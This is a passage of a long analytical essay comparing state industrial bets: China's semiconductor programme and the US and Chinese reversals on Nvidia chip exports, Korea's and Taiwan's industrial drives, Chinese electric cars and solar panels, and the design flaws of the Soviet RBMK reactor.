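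By late 2022, Yangtze Memory was selling flash memory chips that roughly matched the leading Korean and American products. Another company, CXMT, leads the Chinese effort to make high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI processors need. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI processors, the Ascend series, but its success has depended partly on foreign factories. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei used other design companies as go-betweens to get Ascend chips made in Taiwan despite American controls.

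China remains behind in advanced chips. Many analysts put the gap at two years or more, and in 2023 Chinese suppliers met only 9.6 per cent of the country's demand for equipment at 14 to 20 nanometres. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* offers a partial explanation. Chinese companies advanced most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large home market that was often state-supported, or had no established global leader. Advanced chips meet the first two conditions but not the third, because a handful of foreign companies have spent decades building their lead.

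### Did the subsidies raise productivity?

Two studies that tried to measure this directly disagree. The economists Guangwei Li and Lee Branstetter searched the annual reports of 1,657 listed Chinese manufacturers from 2011 to 2018 for mentions of Made in China 2025, according to *Has “Made in China 2025” Caused China’s Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?* from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. Companies in the programme later spent a larger share of their sales on research, but they did not clearly win more patents or become more productive than comparable companies outside it. They received no more subsidy in total, though more of it was labelled for innovation. Most of their advantages over other companies predated the programme.

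Tong, Li and Tian (2024), in *Corner Overtaking*, found the opposite for the Big Fund. They treated its creation in 2014 as a natural experiment and concluded that it significantly raised companies' total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the amount of labour and capital used. The effect was larger for small companies and those with weak management. After the trade dispute with the United States began, it was also larger for companies that depended heavily on foreign countries.

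Both studies may be right, because Li and Branstetter covered all of manufacturing and stopped three years after the plan began, which is a short time to develop a technology. But the positive result is uncertain, because fund managers may have picked companies that were about to grow anyway. Researchers also usually measure productivity from company accounts, where higher prices can look like higher output. When American controls pushed Chinese customers towards Chinese suppliers, those suppliers could have looked more productive without having improved.

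Productivity also does not measure much of what Beijing is paying for, which is insurance against losing foreign supplies. Suppose the domestic industry costs $150 billion, and a cut-off without it would cost the country $500 billion. If domestic chips could fully replace foreign ones, the programme would be worth its price at any chance of a cut-off above 30 per cent, even if it never made any company more productive. If they could prevent only half of the loss, the chance would have to be above 60 per cent.

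### The CHIPS Act and the government's stake in Intel

The American programme was smaller and slower to start. Members of Congress introduced the first version in June 2020, both chambers passed the final CHIPS and Science Act in July 2022, President Biden signed it that August, and the Commerce Department announced its first factory grant in December 2023. The act provided about $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research, along with a tax credit. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission estimated that Chinese state investment was about three times as large.

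The department paid out grants in stages, as companies reached agreed milestones. It had proposed a $750 million grant to Wolfspeed, a maker of power chips, in October 2024, but because of the staging it had paid none of it when the company filed for bankruptcy in June 2025. In Wuhan, the district government had put in money before the founders had shown that they could make anything. Like the trial in the first section, staged payments give the government a chance to stop at each milestone.

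But the protection depended on officials keeping to the rules. In 2022 Intel promised that a factory in Ohio would start production in 2025, but by early 2025 it expected to finish the first part in 2030. In March 2025 President Trump asked Congress to scrap the act, but it did not. On 7 August he called on Intel's chief executive to resign, and on 22 August, after the two had met, he announced that the government would take about 10 per cent of the company. The government took the shares in return for $8.9 billion of grants that it had not yet paid, and the new terms dropped the project milestones and its right to reclaim earlier grants.

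The government gave up its power to stop payments if Intel failed to build, though it can sell the shares and they may prove a good investment. Congress never voted on the purchase, and the reversal took about two weeks. The deal also made the U.S. government a shareholder in a chipmaker, as the Chinese state already was in dozens.

### Four years of decisions on Nvidia's chips

In October 2022 the American government began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China, and it normally refused to grant them. These were then the leading processors for training AI models. Nvidia designed substitutes, the A800 and H800, which could exchange data between chips at only 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its AI model. Washington restricted the substitutes in October 2023, and Nvidia produced another, the H20. The table shows what both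 governments did next.

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would limit Chinese use of data centres abroad | — |
| April–May 2025 | Restricts the H20; drops the AI Diffusion Rule | — |
| July–August 2025 | Allows the H20 again, for 15 per cent of the proceeds | Raises security concerns about the H20 |
| September 2025 | — | Blacklists the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China |
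| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows the more powerful H200 case by case, for 25 per cent of the proceeds | — |
| Early 2026 | — | Restricts purchases of the H200 |
| July–August 2026 | — | Lets selected companies buy limited numbers of H200s |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for data centres abroad that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Still withholds approval for about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong |

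### Why Washington changed course

The H20 reversal took three months. Nobody seems to have learned anything new about the chip in that time, but the trade negotiations had changed, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the reversal. In July 2025 the Commerce Department also dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* describes export controls as moving in step with tariff threats.

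The H200 decision followed the same pattern. Trump met Xi Jinping in October 2025 and announced the sales on 8 December. Under a January 2026 rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury, officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. By one estimate, reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. In eight months, Washington went from blocking the weaker chip to allowing sales of the stronger one. The Congressional Research Service had already pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which raised a legal question about the government's share of the H20 proceeds.

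Exports started slowly. In February 2026 an official told a House committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told the House that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Three people told The Information that Kessler had meanwhile pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

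Remote access is the clearest case of evidence eventually changing American policy. Export controls on physical chips did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in data centres abroad. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have narrowed that gap, but Trump took office five days after its release. In May 2025 his administration dropped the rule amid complaints from industry and allied governments, and promised a replacement that did not come for eighteen months.

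The Commerce Department had evidence of trouble throughout. In 2024 it opened an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers and that officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in the same month it dropped the rule. The House passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, but the Senate did not take it up. The administration acted only in November, days after Huang resigned over his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Nvidia's board soon reinstated him. By then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the Commerce Department had moved too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

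The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the new rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Departments rarely publicize that others wrote their rules. Apparently Commerce, which had the evidence, did not want to act on it, and rival officials, reporters and members of Congress forced the change.

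Scrutiny continued in December, when senators of both parties publicly questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about smuggling. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked why the government had let him put profits ahead of security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). China has no equivalent hearings, and nobody there has publicly questioned a minister about the H200.

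### Why Beijing changed course

Beijing once tried to secure access to Nvidia's chips. When its antitrust regulator approved a takeover by Nvidia in 2020, it required the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. In July 2025, weeks after Washington again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the chip. That September, Chinese officials effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip, and the antitrust regulator accused Nvidia of breaking the 2020 terms.

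The Congressional Research Service interprets these moves as bargaining for better chips. That would explain why one regulator turned chips away while another punished Nvidia over terms meant to guarantee their supply. But when Washington offered a better chip, the H200, Beijing held that back too. Beijing may have been waiting for an even better offer, but its more likely motive now is to protect the market for domestic chips.

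In July 2026 the Chinese government planned to let companies including Alibaba, the TikTok owner ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of H200 chips. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that the purpose was to "temporarily ease" a shortage of computing for training advanced models while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Companies had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running models after training). The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China.

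By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 waited in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The 600,000 figure came from two unnamed people. American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the figure is right, most of the stockpile probably arrived after Kessler's testimony in July.

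Beijing relaxed the restriction partly because of what it could learn from prices. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times as much as a year earlier. Officials in 2026 could see how badly companies wanted the chips, and the companies could also tell them in private. Beijing had no such price signal for grain in 1959. The relaxation was small, but it came within about six months of the restriction.

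### Counting the reversals

If a reversal is any decision that undoes an earlier decision by the same government about Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips, Washington made four and Beijing made one. Washington dropped the Diffusion Rule after four months, allowed the H20 again three months after restricting it, allowed a chip of the H100's class after three years, and restored limits on remote access after eighteen months. Beijing partly relaxed its restriction on the H200. A looser definition would add Washington's restriction of the H20, which earlier rules had left legal, and Beijing's turn against chips whose supply it had tried to secure in 2020, for a total of five American reversals and two Chinese ones.

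The count probably makes Beijing look steadier than it was. The United States publishes its rules and officials testify about them, while most of what outsiders know about Chinese import decisions comes from anonymous sources. The two ministries that handle those decisions did not answer questions about the Hong Kong stockpile. Beijing could have changed its private instructions several times without anyone reporting it.

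A high count of reversals does not mean better error correction either. Trade bargaining drove the decisions on the H20 and H200. The Diffusion Rule had barely begun when it was dropped, so its end reflected a new president and lobbying more than evidence that it had failed. Among the American reversals, only the return of limits on remote access clearly responded to evidence that a policy was failing. The Chinese relaxation did too, so each side made one evidence-led reversal. Beijing's was about a year faster, but it had less to admit because it could allow some imports without giving up self-reliance, whereas the American rule amounted to an admission that dropping the earlier one had left a gap.

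This comparison gives little support to the idea that democracies always correct mistakes faster. It does show a democracy correcting a mistake that the responsible department preferred to leave alone. It also shows how much American chip policy depended on one person. Trump announced the H200 sales and the Intel purchase without a vote in Congress, which is closer to how a personalist ruler decides than the label "democracy" suggests, although courts, elections and congressional hearings still constrain him afterwards.

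### Who kept more options open?

Beijing acted more cautiously than its slogans suggested. It pressed companies to buy domestic chips but let them rent foreign ones abroad. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports an estimate that rented capacity made up about 30 per cent of the AI computing available to Chinese firms. Nvidia also had 55 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025. Companies could therefore keep training models on the best hardware while the domestic industry developed. Waiting had large benefits and fairly small drawbacks, because companies that rented could stop when domestic chips improved and would have no expensive processors left over.

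Both foreign sources were vulnerable because they depended on American permission. The November rule covers data centres that provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure American controls use, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That threshold is roughly 760 H100s, and data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had expected the computing power available to Chinese firms abroad to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

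The damage was immediate. Tencent warned that it could take longer to develop a future AI model, Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term plans for data centres, and bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for chips that ByteDance would have used in Malaysia. Chinese suppliers could not easily make up the shortfall. SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

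Beijing could still admit the stockpile in Hong Kong with a single decision. American rules give the H200 the same processing score as the H100, so 600,000 H200s equal more than half of the computing power that Chinese companies were expected to be able to use abroad at the end of 2026. Waiting is costly, because servers built around those chips would be worth about 450 billion yuan at October's unofficial price, more than the whole third phase of the Big Fund. That price would fall if all the chips came in at once, and they lose value every time Nvidia releases a better one.

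Washington has a harder problem, because selling chips to China and refusing to sell them both do lasting damage. It cannot take back a chip once it is sold, and the buyer can train models on it for years. But refusing to sell encourages Chinese companies to build and buy Chinese chips, and customers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's processors may not come back. Licensing helps a little, because officials can stop granting licences.

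By that reasoning, renting was the safer way to let China use American chips, because a data centre can lock out a customer overnight. Yet Washington restricted renting while still allowing H200 sales, and Bessent said days later that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The best defence of the rental restriction is that data centres abroad can hold Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington bars from sale to China. A licence to rent only older chips would have met that concern while restricting less.

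Nvidia then made the question partly moot by stopping H200 shipments itself, despite having American permission (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, concluded that China "cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders". China could draw the same conclusion about American licences. Washington's frequent reversals have kept its own options open, but together they have given China more reason to stop buying American chips.

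### What would settle the bet

The simplest test of self-reliance is what Chinese companies buy when they have a choice. In October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. That is about three-quarters as much as the Big Fund's third phase. Either the companies think domestic chips are worse than even Nvidia's weaker ones, or they cannot get enough domestic chips. If they chose Chinese processors for training while Nvidia's were freely available, that would be strong evidence that the bet had worked.

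The other thing to watch is whether China can make advanced chips in volume with its own equipment, above all its own lithography machines, which print the circuits. After the November rule, chip designers such as Biren said they had switched to domestic suppliers, but an analyst quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* said companies might not know when they could get factory capacity, or how much. If lithography is still the bottleneck in 2030, the year by which Beijing meant to lead the world, the advanced part of the programme will have missed Beijing's goal, though the older chips could still justify some of the money.

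A widening gap between Chinese and American AI models would also be evidence against the bet, but only if Chinese companies could have avoided it by buying American chips. They could have done so in late 2025 and early 2026, when Beijing's own restrictions caused part of the shortage. It is less clear that anyone would have sold them the chips after November 2026.

American controls have made self-reliance look wiser, since China lost access to at least one Nvidia product in each of 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026. But American officials justified the controls partly by pointing to China's plans for a self-sufficient industry, so those plans may have helped cause the loss of access they were meant to guard against. Nobody can know what Washington would have done if China had kept buying American chips without announcing plans to replace them.

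It is not yet clear whether China's bet on chips will succeed, and whether Beijing would hear that it was failing matters as much as whether it fails. So far the signs are better than in 2022, when officials were afraid even to prepare for the end of zero-COVID. In November 2026 Tao's article in the Global Times quoted a Chinese analyst who expected the gap with the best American models to persist "for quite some time" and named lithography as a remaining bottleneck. Xi has made technological self-reliance a personal cause, but a party newspaper can still print that it is not yet complete. Evidence that the programme should stop would be a much harder test of whether bad news reaches Beijing.

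## South Korea and Taiwan: industrial bets under autocracy that paid off

The outcome of China's chip bet is still unknown, but South Korea and Taiwan made comparable bets in the 1970s, also under dictatorship, and both ended up with industries among the best in the world. They are the strongest evidence against the claim that autocracies bet badly. Dictators who raise growth seem to be rare, so the two cases are weak evidence of how autocracies usually perform, but they help show what an autocracy needs for such a bet to succeed.

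### Park's heavy industry drive

General Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in a coup in 1961 and then won three presidential elections. In October 1972 he dissolved parliament and brought in a constitution that let him stay in power without winning another popular election. Three months later he announced the heavy and chemical industry drive, which favoured steel, nonferrous metals such as copper and aluminium, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals.

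Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, traces the drive to a security scare. In 1969 President Nixon announced that America's allies in Asia could no longer count on its direct military help, and North Korea had spent the 1960s building up its arms industry while the South had none. South Korean planners chose industries that could supply arms production and in which Japan had already succeeded. They copied parts of the drive from a Japanese economic plan for 1958 to 1968.

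In 1969 the World Bank helped block financing for a Korean steel mill, concluding that the country "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". Japanese reparations paid for much of the mill instead, and Nippon Steel supplied the technology. By 1981 the mill, in Pohang, was competitive on world markets.

The drive relied mainly on cheap credit. The government controlled the banks and told them where to lend. By 1978 these "policy loans" made up about half of domestic credit, and their interest rates averaged five percentage points below those on ordinary loans. Inflation was so high that manufacturers paid a real interest rate of about minus 8.6 per cent on bank loans between 1971 and 1975, according to *Korea's Stabilization Policies*, so they repaid less in real terms than they had borrowed. Key industries could also choose between a five-year tax holiday, an investment tax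 credit and faster write-offs, and they were exempt from most import duties on their supplies. Park's staff decided how large each factory should be. They asked particular chaebol, the family-run conglomerates, to build the factories instead of inviting bids, and a chaebol that refused risked losing support for its existing businesses.

### What Lane found

Lane compares targeted and untargeted manufacturing industries from 1967 to 1986. The two groups developed similarly before 1973, so Lane attributes the gap that opened afterwards to the drive. Output grew over 100 per cent more in the targeted industries than in the others, and output per worker grew over 15 per cent more. The targeted industries also became 10 percentage points more likely to have a comparative advantage in world trade, meaning their products made up a larger share of the country's exports than of the world's.

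These effects lasted after the government withdrew its support in 1979. The targeted industries kept their larger share of manufacturing output and jobs, and much of the improvement in exports appeared only in the 1980s. Industries that bought steel, chemicals and other targeted products also expanded, but the targeted industries' suppliers gained little.

Lane compared Korean industries with the same industries abroad to check that heavy industry was not simply booming everywhere, and the pattern held. But the gap between targeted and untargeted industries could also have opened because the untargeted ones lost out. Kim and Leipziger's World Bank study *Korea* (1993) reports that light industry's share of credit fell from 66 per cent in 1973–74 to 40 per cent in 1975–79. Lane finds that investment in untargeted industries did not fall, which makes it unlikely that the targeted ones grew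 only at their expense, though untargeted investment might have risen faster without the drive.

Lane also does not try to measure what the drive cost or whether it made the country as a whole richer. Almost any industry will grow if a government gives it enough cheap capital, so total factor productivity is a better test than growth of whether the capital was well used. The productivity results are modest, with plants in targeted industries between 0 and 6 per cent more productive than other plants between 1980 and 1986.

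### Debt, idle factories and a change of course

South Korea's foreign debt rose from $4 billion in 1973 to $15 billion in 1978. By 1981 it was $32.4 billion, or 49 per cent of GDP, making the country the world's fourth-largest debtor, according to *External Debt and Macroeconomic Performance in South Korea* (Collins and Park, 1989). Before the 1979 oil shock, the debt was less alarming than these totals suggest because exports were growing so fast. The debt-service ratio (repayments and interest as a share of export earnings) fell from 14.2 per cent in 1973 to between 10 and 12 per cent in 1978, according to K-Developedia, an online archive of Korean development policy. The industrial drive contributed to a 4.8 per cent fall in output in 1980, but so did a failed harvest, higher oil prices and political turmoil.

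The worst project was the Changwon complex, begun in 1976 to make heavy machinery, including generating equipment for the state power company. The power company then switched to nuclear plants, which removed much of the demand, and the government halted part of the work in 1979. Changwon ran far below capacity for years.

Critics disagree about how far such failures outweigh the successes. According to Kim and Leipziger, Yoo found that capital earned lower returns in heavy industry than elsewhere and that the drive did not improve Korea's export competitiveness relative to Taiwan's. Stern and colleagues classed steel and cars as successes but fertiliser, aluminium and machinery as failures, and saw no sign that Korean officials were better at picking winners than officials in other countries. In a 1987 report, the World Bank called the drive overambitious but doubted that anyone could show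 that another policy would have worked better. Part of the disagreement is about timing, because Yoo's evidence came from the years around 1980, when factories stood idle, while Lane's covers several more years in which exports caught up. Heavy industry passed the government's target of half of all exports by 1983, about three years late.

South Korea's industrial drive clearly changed what the country could make. It is much less certain that the drive made Koreans richer than a gentler policy would have, since Taiwan grew about as fast without depriving its light industry of credit.

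South Korean officials were able to tell Park that the drive was in trouble. From early 1978, economists at the Economic Planning Board, the government's main economic agency, and at a state research institute pressed him to change course, according to K-Developedia's *Macroeconomic stabilization*. In April 1979 the government announced a programme to moderate investment in heavy industry and cut export subsidies. Other ministries opposed it, and Park ordered the subsidies to continue. His intelligence chief shot him dead that October. General Chun Doo-hwan, who then took power, carried out the programme, and in August and October 1980 the government forced mergers and cancelled investments.

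Lane dates the end of the drive to Park's death, but the retreat had begun six months earlier. Development Asia's *Building Public Support for Major Policy Reforms* says Park eventually endorsed the programme, but his order on subsidies makes it doubtful he would have carried it out as fully as Chun did. The first programme came a little over a year after the economists began to complain, and the main cuts more than two years after. That is about as long as Mao's government took to send large-scale relief after the first reports of famine deaths, but the harm from South Korea's delay was mostly financial.

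The exit also did some damage. K-Developedia's *Industrial rationalization* criticises the government for choosing which companies to restructure without reasonable standards. Only the chaebol could afford to take over failing firms, so the mergers made them more dominant, and the state continued to share their risks. The same account links that arrangement to the chaebol's overinvestment in the early 1990s and to the financial crisis of 1997.

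### Taiwan starts small

Taiwan's state risked far less at first. The Kuomintang, the nationalist party that had fled there from mainland China, had ruled under martial law since 1949. In the early 1970s Sun Yun-suan, the economics minister, and Pan Wen-yuan, an engineer at the American company RCA, planned an electronics industry for Taiwan. Pan estimated that it could acquire chip technology in four years for about $10 million. The government set up the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973, and in 1976 ITRI signed a ten-year licence for RCA's technology.

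The licence included training at RCA for ITRI's engineers. Meanwhile, ITRI built a demonstration plant in Taiwan to make chips for the world market. Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) notes that some officials and overseas engineers objected, arguing that the state should create good conditions for innovation and leave manufacturing to others. The plant ended up with better yields (a higher share of working chips) than RCA's own factories, according to *Semiconductor industry in Taiwan*. In 1980 ITRI spun it off as United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), with public and private money.

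The next stage cost tens of millions of dollars. ITRI ran a programme to develop more advanced chips. Morris Chang, who became its president after 25 years at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments, doubted that these chips could compete with the world's best. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* describes how he used the programme to found Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in 1987 to make chips that other companies designed. The Dutch company Philips supplied capital and technology and, according to Design & Reuse's *A Brief History of TSMC* (2012), took 28 per cent of the shares. The Taiwanese state held less than half, so private investors shared the largest risk. The government lifted martial law a few months after TSMC was founded.

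Building an industry in small stages is valuable even when it doesn't reduce the total cost. Suppose an industry costs 100 to build, has a one-in-four chance of success and is worth 300 if it succeeds. A government that spends the whole 100 at once loses 25 on average. Suppose instead that it spends 10 on a pilot plant, then 20 on a first company if the plant works, then the last 70 if the company succeeds, and that each of the first two stages has a one-in-two chance of success. The total cost and overall odds are the same, but the government now spends 37.5 on average for an expected return of 75. It gains 37.5 on average because it usually stops before the most expensive stage.

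Taiwan could have stopped after the demonstration plant or after UMC and lost little, because the trained engineers could have found work in other electronics companies. South Korea's planners also divided their drive into four phases over about ten years, but by the second phase they had committed so much of the country's credit that a failure threatened the banks.

TSMC's success wasn't due to autocracy alone. Most of its growth came after Taiwan began to democratise, and elected governments continued to support the industry. *The Taiwanese Approach*, the National Academies' record of an American panel on the subject, gives entrepreneurs most of the credit, but also credits well-timed government policies.

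### Export markets

One explanation for these successes is that exports gave the rulers feedback that their officials could not fake, as the bomb test did for Stalin. A Korean official could invent a production figure but could not make a foreign customer buy the steel. Kim and Leipziger stress that the government accepted international prices as the measure of success, and banks treated export performance as evidence that a company deserved credit. Chip buyers tested ITRI's demonstration plant in the same way.

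Pohang and Changwon fit this explanation fairly well. Pohang's managers aimed to export from the start, while Changwon depended on one domestic customer. But Pohang also had a protected domestic market, strong management and a proven technology, so exports were not the only difference.

Exports are also a weaker test when the state subsidises them. A company with free capital can sell abroad at a price that would ruin an unsubsidised one, so rising sales show that the product works but not that the investment was worthwhile. And a ruler can soften the test when he dislikes the result. When demand for supertankers collapsed just as the conglomerate Hyundai was launching its ships, Park's government created demand by favouring oil imports carried in Korean-built vessels. This policy may have saved a good industry from a temporary slump, but it could also have rescued a bad one.

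Competition at home can give a second signal. *From catch-up to frontier* (2024) argues that Korean support worked because the government gave it to several firms in the same market and made them compete. The government did this in some industries, but in others Park's staff picked a single company, and the mergers of 1980 guaranteed some firms a monopoly.

### Advisers, parties and a threat from outside

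A different explanation, which fits Taiwan better than South Korea, is that capable officials restrained the leader. The Kuomintang relied on a professional bureaucracy, according to the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*, and ITRI's advisory committee drew on engineers who had made careers in the United States. Taipei could not end those careers, so the engineers could safely criticize its plans. They had no veto, though, and those who objected in 1976 lost the argument.

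South Korea had the same kind of expertise, including economists trained in America, and its civil service recruited by competitive exam. But after 1972 nobody could overrule Park, and the economists took more than a year to persuade him even partly. His drive counts against the view that personalist rulers always make worse bets, since he made the largest bet in either country when he had the fewest constraints. The outside institutions that did constrain him were not always right either. If South Korea had followed the World Bank's advice in 1969, the Pohang steelworks would not have been built.

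The threat from North Korea may explain why Park tolerated frank experts. Egorov and Sonin argue that insecure rulers prefer loyal but mediocre officials, but they assume that the main threat comes from the ruler's own circle. Park feared an invasion, and incompetent officials would have left him without weapons. Taiwan's leaders had a similar reason to fear mainland China. But Mao also saw powerful enemies abroad and still purged the minister who warned him, so an outside threat is not enough by itself to make a ruler tolerate frank experts.

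### Catching up

The most convincing explanation is that both countries were catching up. South Korea copied Japan's choice of industries, and Taiwan bought a process that RCA already used. The example in the first section showed that an autocrat's speed helps most in that situation and distorted reports do the least harm.

But catching up did not guarantee success. Japan had also shown that aluminium and heavy machinery could be profitable, yet Korea's projects in both failed. Fertiliser technology was well understood too, but the cost of raw materials made the Korean plants unprofitable. A government that adopts a proven technology knows the product can be made, but not what its inputs will cost at home or who will buy it. Catching up also helps only if the ruler is willing to copy. In the Great Leap Forward, China tried to catch up with Britain and America in steel, but Mao replaced their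 method with small furnaces run by peasants.

Catching up is harder when the leading technology keeps improving. A good steel mill stayed competitive for many years, while a chip process could be outdated within a few. The process Taiwan licensed in 1976 was already behind the industry's best, and by 1987 TSMC needed newer technology from Philips. Taiwan coped because everyone in the industry knew that progress meant smaller circuits, and each step could build on the previous one. TSMC's business model was untested because no large company had earned all its income from making other firms' chips. The state took that risk with partners, and only after eleven years of smaller steps.

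South Korea and Taiwan could copy Japan. When nobody knows which direction technology will take, there is no such model, and the chance of success falls back towards that of an ordinary gamble. Trials become valuable again, and so do subordinates who report the results honestly. The Korean and Taiwanese record is therefore weak evidence that autocratic bets would succeed under such uncertainty.

### China's electric cars and solar panels

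China's electric car programme was closer to a frontier bet than Park's steel mills were, because no country had an established lead in electric cars when Beijing began supporting them. According to *汽车大战* ("Car War", 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer, China made about 70 per cent of the world's electric cars and more than 80 per cent of its battery cells in 2025. By the article's estimate, the direct cost of making an electric car in China is at least 30 per cent lower than that of a comparable one in rich countries. China's share of solar panel manufacturing is also above 80 per cent.

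Both industries earn very little for their size. Profits across the Chinese car industry fell by 20 per cent in the first half of 2026, leaving a margin of 3.8 per cent of sales. A carmaker now nets about 1,500 yuan on a car that sells for 100,000, according to industry figures in *Rising raw material costs hit Chinese carmakers’ profit margins, price war plans* (Ren, 2026). Solar companies are doing worse, and six of the largest panel and component makers lost a combined 25 billion yuan ($3.7 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement*. Most of the six lost less in the third quarter than in the second, but much of the solar supply chain has now lost money for three years in a row.

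These losses do not prove that the bets were bad. Foreign buyers got cheap panels, China gained an industry that others struggle to match, and growing demand may absorb some of the excess capacity. A price war is also a cheaper way to learn which firms are inefficient than backing a single national champion with no rival for comparison. But this works only if the losing firms exit, and many have not. Zhai (2026), in *Zombie Automakers Are Fueling China’s Export Chaos*, blames local governments that protect their own carmakers, and the Economic Observer adds that the same governments encouraged the excess building.

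In September 2026 Beijing introduced standards meant to stop solar companies selling below cost, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). It began cutting excess capacity in coal and steel around 2015, but pv magazine's *Why China is struggling to consolidate its PV industry* (2026) describes how much harder this is proving in solar. Chun's government could force a handful of chaebol to merge within months, whereas Beijing has to deal with many companies, each with a local government that wants to keep its factories open. Spreading the bet across many Chinese firms made it more likely that some would succeed, but it also meant that more local governments would protect the failing ones.

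## Nuclear power: Soviet, British, French and German decisions compared

China could let many firms compete to make solar panels, but a government that wants nuclear power usually has to pick one or two reactor designs and keep them for decades. The Soviet Union, Britain and France each committed to a design between 1965 and 1974. Germany built a successful fleet of reactors and then closed it. Because all four countries bet on roughly the same technology, we can compare their regimes more closely than in most cases.

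### A Soviet reactor that sped up as it lost water

In June 1969 two Soviet ministries chose the RBMK, a large graphite reactor, for a new power station at Chernobyl in Ukraine. Planners had compared it with two other designs and rated it the worst on engineering and economic grounds. The ministries had approved a gas-cooled reactor but switched after nine months because equipment for the RBMK was easier to get. This account comes from a Soviet commission led by the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg, whose 1991 findings appear in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

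When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Slow neutrons do this best, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons. In most Western reactors, water both cools the fuel and moderates the neutrons, so the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away. In the Soviet RBMK, graphite was the moderator, and the water mainly carried off heat and absorbed some neutrons. When the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction sped up and produced more heat, which made more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, after the steam bubbles, or voids.

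Roughly half a per cent of the neutrons in a reactor emerge seconds late, and that delay makes the reactor controllable. Engineers call this share beta. If a disturbance adds more than one beta of reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow), the reaction no longer depends on the late neutrons, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The designers of the Soviet RBMK reactor calculated that a total loss of water would add about two beta at first and then shut the reactor down. Later calculations, starting in 1980, gave about five beta and no shutdown.

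The control rods had a separate flaw. They absorb neutrons, so lowering them into the core should stop the reaction. Below each rod hung a length of graphite, which kept water out of the channel while the rod was raised. The graphite was shorter than the core, leaving 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When a fully raised rod began to fall, the graphite pushed that water out, and the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. The rods also took 18 seconds to enter the core fully. In the wrong conditions, pressing the emergency button would therefore raise the power before lowering it.

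### Who knew before 1986

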